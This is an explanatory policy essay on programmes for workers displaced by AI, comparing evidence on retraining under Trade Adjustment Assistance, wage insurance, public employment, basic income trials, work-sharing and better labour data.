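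The best-known evaluation, which the research firm Mathematica published in 2012, compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not joined. After four years, participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings but had not made up for the income they missed while training. Mathematica put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant. Many participants had the bad luck to finish training during the Great Recession, and they may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't see.

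Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used a better comparison. The Labor Department assigned each application to an investigator, who decided whether imports had caused the layoffs. Some investigators were much more lenient than others, so similar groups of workers from the same industry could get different decisions by chance. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers through census records. Those who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 of income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

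By the tenth year, they no longer earned more than the others. Hyman suspects their new skills had gone out of date, because the gains faded only in states where training was short. Two years of training and benefits cost about $50,000, and he estimates an annual return of between 0 and 9.1 percent. He considers this a lower bound, partly because not everyone the investigators approved took part.

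Even a good programme can fail if it reaches too few people. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, Trade Adjustment Assistance covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

Broader training programmes have done worse. In a national randomised trial of federal job centres, offering people money for training on top of advice did not raise their earnings within 30 months.

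Sector-based programmes have much better results. They pick an industry that is hiring, design the course with its employers, and help participants with problems such as childcare. In 2020, Lawrence Katz and three co-authors reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found that they raised earnings by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. One programme, Year Up, raised earnings by over $7,000 a year. It costs about $28,000 per participant, and employers pay more than half of that.

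These programmes screen their applicants and mostly serve low-paid workers, many of them young, so a 55-year-old office clerk might gain less from them. Several of the most successful programmes train people for IT support and office jobs, which AI may soon be able to do. Those programmes would then have to train people for other occupations, and their success has depended on choosing occupations well.

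### Wage insurance

Wage insurance covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 or over, who could take it instead of training. It paid up to half the gap for up to two years, capped at $10,000 in total, and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year.

Suppose a 55-year-old supervisor loses a job that paid $70,000 and finds one that pays $50,000. Half the gap is $10,000 a year, so he reaches the $10,000 limit after one year. His income is $60,000 in the first year and $50,000 in the second. Over the two years he loses $40,000 in pay and recovers a quarter of it. If his new job paid $51,000, he would receive nothing.

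*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) studied 76,500 workers who had left about 1,000 firms. It compared people who lost their jobs shortly after turning 50 with people who were slightly too young to qualify for wage insurance. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove that effect, the study subtracted the change in employment at age 50 among workers whose applications for Trade Adjustment Assistance had failed.

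Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four. Not counting the insurance payments, they earned about $18,000 more over four years than workers just below the age limit, who earned $68,630. Nearly all of the gain came from finding work sooner. Starting pay and job quality were about the same in both groups, although the researchers had expected that some people might settle for worse jobs.

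The programme more than paid for itself. Hyman and colleagues estimate that it cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and saved the government about $10,800. Slightly over half of the saving came from lower spending on unemployment benefits. That part would be smaller in an ordinary programme, because TAA participants could draw benefits for up to three years and most American workers can draw them for only six months. But the extra tax on higher earnings, around $5,000, would cover the cost by itself.

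These results come from a programme open to fewer than 0.3 percent of new claimants of unemployment benefits, and employers didn't know which applicants were eligible. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) warns that under a national programme, employers might offer lower wages, knowing that the government would top them up. Eligible workers might also take jobs that would have gone to other unemployed people, especially when few employers are hiring.

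The details also matter a lot. A Canadian programme that covered 75 percent of the gap but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks had modest effects. More than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks.

The economist Robert Litan has proposed wage insurance in several forms since the 1980s. Quality Magazine describes a version he designed with Lori Kletzer, which would cover full-time workers who had been in their jobs for at least two years and lost them because of a plant closing, a relocation or job cuts. It would pay 30 to 70 percent of the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 a year. At 50 percent, the supervisor would receive $10,000 in each full year of coverage.

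*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, October 2026) sets out a costed plan for protecting workers from disruption by AI. Such insurance can be cheap while displacement is low. In 2005, Litan and two co-authors estimated that national wage insurance would cost about $25 a year for each American worker. About 1.1 million people now lose long-held jobs each year. If 40 percent of them claimed an average of $5,600, the cost would be about $2.5 billion a year, or $15 per worker. If AI multiplied the number of claims by five, the cost would exceed the $10 billion from Cuban's tax.

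The old TAA limit of $50,000 would exclude many of the people AI is most likely to displace. A programmer whose pay falls from $130,000 to $80,000 would get nothing. Raising the limit would include her, but public money would then go to somebody who still earns more than most taxpayers.

### Public jobs

Greg Casar's bill would spend most of its AI tax on a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care. Casar told the New York Times that training alone would be like "swimming lessons on the Titanic", according to TaxProf Blog. He modelled the agency on the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s, and in The American Prospect he set the goal of creating jobs as fast as AI eliminates them.

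The original programme employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in 1938, roughly 6 percent of the American workforce. The same share today would be about 10 million people. Employing them at $50,000 each would cost $500 billion a year. A 3 percent tax would raise that much only if AI sales reached almost $17 trillion, about half of US output. Casar's bill would raise the rate as unemployment rose, but the rate would have to rise far above 3 percent to fund a programme of this size.

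Public employment programmes had little or no effect on whether people worked afterwards, and sometimes a negative one, according to a 2018 review of more than 200 studies of employment programmes by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber. In the 1970s, American cities also used federal money for public jobs to pay some staff they would have hired anyway.

Other evidence is more favourable, because a public job can be worth having even if it doesn't lead to other work. In 2020, the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a job to everyone who had been out of work for over a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes and better mental health, and felt more valued by others. The programme cost about €30,000 a year per participant, close to what a person's long-term unemployment costs the state. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a reform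 that made a rural work programme more reliable raised poor households' earnings by about 14 percent, mostly because private employers had to pay more.

The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) suggests a smaller version in which people could choose public work, for example with the Census Bureau, instead of unemployment benefits. She thinks the main obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed in the United States is health insurance. Workers who lose their jobs can usually keep their employer's plan for a while, but they must pay the employer's share as well as their own. In 2025, the average family plan cost about $27,000 a year, more than the average unemployment benefit.

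### Basic income

A basic income would also reach people who have never had a job. The largest American trial ran from 2020 to 2023 in Texas and Illinois. The research group OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped to fund, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40. A control group of 2,000 similar people received $50 a month.

In OpenResearch's 2024 results, recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower. They used most of the extra time for leisure and did not find better jobs. They spent about $310 more a month, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport.

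Stress and worries about food eased in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. The researchers found no improvement in physical health over the three years, even though recipients used more medical care.

Recipients lost about 12 cents of their own earnings for each dollar they received, so they were still much better off. The effect on work was larger than the one Jones and Marinescu found for Alaska's much smaller dividend, but far short of a mass withdrawal from the labour force.

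A permanent payment could affect people's decisions about work more than a temporary one. Three years of $1,000 a month is $36,000, and few people would give up a career for that. Over forty years it is $480,000, which might persuade more people to retire early or never start a demanding job. It might also give people the confidence to train for several years, which would be risky if the money were about to stop.

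A trial with 1,000 recipients also can't show what would happen to wages and rents if everyone in a city received the money, or how people would respond to the taxes that paid for it. Payments of $12,000 a year to 260 million adults would cost about $3.1 trillion. The government could recover much of that by taxing people who don't need the money, but their tax rates would have to rise.

The participants had not been displaced by AI either, and they could find work easily for most of the trial because employers were short of staff. Marinescu (2025), who also studied Alaska, argues in *Resilient by Design* that discouraging work matters less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy. If there are 90 jobs for 100 people and one person stops looking, someone else can take the job that person might have found.

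### Who should qualify

Politicians often promise help specifically for people who lose their jobs to AI. The US Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) program showed how hard it is to limit help to one cause of job loss. In its first six years, officials rejected every application because workers could not show, as the law required, that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their layoffs.

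Congress later loosened the test, so that imports only had to be an important cause. According to the Cato Institute, it tightened the test again in 1981, requiring imports to matter at least as much as any other cause. The Reagan administration also judged claims more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years.

AI would be even harder to isolate than trade as a cause of job loss. Suppose an insurer dismisses 100 people in the year after it buys an AI system, merges with a competitor and loses a large contract. An official might decide that AI contributed enough for all 100 to qualify, or reject them all because the merger mattered more. TAA investigators could at least look for falling sales or a factory moving abroad, although Hyman and colleagues note that the investigators needed considerable discretion to separate the effects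 of trade from those of automation.

The Century Foundation proposes certifying workers partly from a government list of affected occupations. That would be faster, but officials would still need information about each layoff. If they relied on the list alone, they would help an accounts clerk whose employer went bankrupt and reject a warehouse planner who lost their job to software.

A list of lost jobs leaves out people who were never hired. A computer science graduate who would have become a junior programmer can't name the company that would have employed her, let alone prove that AI was the reason it didn't. She usually can't claim unemployment benefits either.

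Leibenluft therefore wants most help to be available whatever the cause, with extra support for people who face particular harm. He thinks it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker who lost a job to AI much more than a low-paid worker who lost one for another reason. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. By contrast, Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that uneven effects call for targeted and adaptive policy instead of sweeping intervention.

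General help costs more and still doesn't reach everyone. The Economic Security Project points out that most unemployed Americans may not apply for benefits. Third Way proposes a national system that would guarantee a basic benefit and make more people eligible. If that system covered new graduates, as Australia's unemployment benefit does, they could qualify without showing that they had lost anything.

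In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run both benefits and retraining, partly to help them recruit members. Unions in Denmark and Sweden already have close ties to unemployment insurance funds. Leibenluft reports that American unions filed many Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) applications and helped workers claim what they were owed, so there is some reason to think union-run programs would reach more workers.

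### Paying employers to keep people

Preventing a layoff may cost less than repairing the damage afterwards. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says companies can retrain and redeploy staff instead of cutting jobs, but it does not present voluntary action as a substitute for government policy.

Under the training credit that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed, an employer that spent $8,000 teaching one person machine learning or prompt engineering would get $2,400 back. That could persuade a company to retrain an employee it was close to keeping, but it would rarely save a $70,000 job that software can do for $20,000.

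Direct subsidies for keeping staff are stronger but can be very wasteful. In 2020, the US government gave small businesses forgivable loans if they kept paying their workers. David Autor and nine co-authors estimated that the loans cost between $170,000 and $257,000 for each job saved for a year, because most of the money went to businesses that would have kept their staff anyway.

Work-sharing limits this waste by paying only for hours that employers cut. A firm might put five people on four-day weeks instead of dismissing one, and the state would replace part of their lost pay. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied Italy's programme after the 2008 crisis and found that it saved many jobs while it lasted. But at firms with permanent problems, the jobs disappeared once the payments ended, and the programme had meanwhile kept workers from moving to healthier firms.

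Employers and unions can also provide such help themselves. In the 1960s, the meatpacker Armour financed an automation fund that managers, union representatives and outside experts ran together. Leibenluft says they learned from early mistakes and combined retraining with help moving to other towns.

### Collecting better data first

Some members of Congress want to measure the problem before deciding how much to spend on it. Casar and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill that would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, study the jobs that AI creates, eliminates and changes. Osmonbekov reports that the bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would track layoffs, improve official forecasts for occupations affected by automation and study a rapid retraining programme.

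Layoff data alone would miss people employers never hire. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent data on how firms use AI and closer tracking of moves between jobs. Monthly hiring figures by age and occupation would be especially useful, since that is where private payroll records first showed a gap. Companies can report these figures without having to say whether AI was the reason for any change.

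Better evidence on the programmes would also help. Anthropic has promised $200 million for research that includes trials of promising policies, according to Huamani. The TAA wage insurance study appeared more than a decade after the programme's permanent version began in 2009, so results from trials that start during a wave of layoffs would come too late for the first people affected.

### Temporary and lasting job losses

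If AI causes a wave of layoffs but employers soon need people for other work, the most useful programmes support people between jobs and help them move into new ones, as unemployment benefits, wage insurance and sector-based training do. Work-sharing suits a firm that expects to need its staff again within months, such as one that loses customers in a recession, but not a call centre that has permanently replaced its staff with software.

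If demand for labour falls permanently, these programmes lose much of their value. Training can't place 100 people in 90 jobs, and two years of wage insurance does little for someone whose pay stays $20,000 lower until retirement. Public jobs become more attractive, because the fact that they seldom lead to private ones then matters little. A basic income also becomes more attractive, for the reason Marinescu gives, but it would require far more revenue than the AI taxes now before Congress could raise.

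Governments won't know at first whether job losses will be brief or lasting. US unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 and was below 4 percent by the end of 2021, whereas many towns that lost factories to Chinese imports had not recovered after a decade. Anthropic's framework ties its proposals to national unemployment of 5 percent, 10 percent and an unspecified higher level. These thresholds would prevent an expensive response to a small problem, but high unemployment can be brief, and a lasting fall in demand for labour may appear first as lower pay or fewer people looking for work.

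Marinescu proposes preparing flexible support for both cases. Congress could, for example, extend unemployment benefits automatically for as long as jobs remained scarce, and convert them into a longer-term income guarantee if the scarcity lasted for years. People would not have to wait for help until economists agreed on what AI had done.
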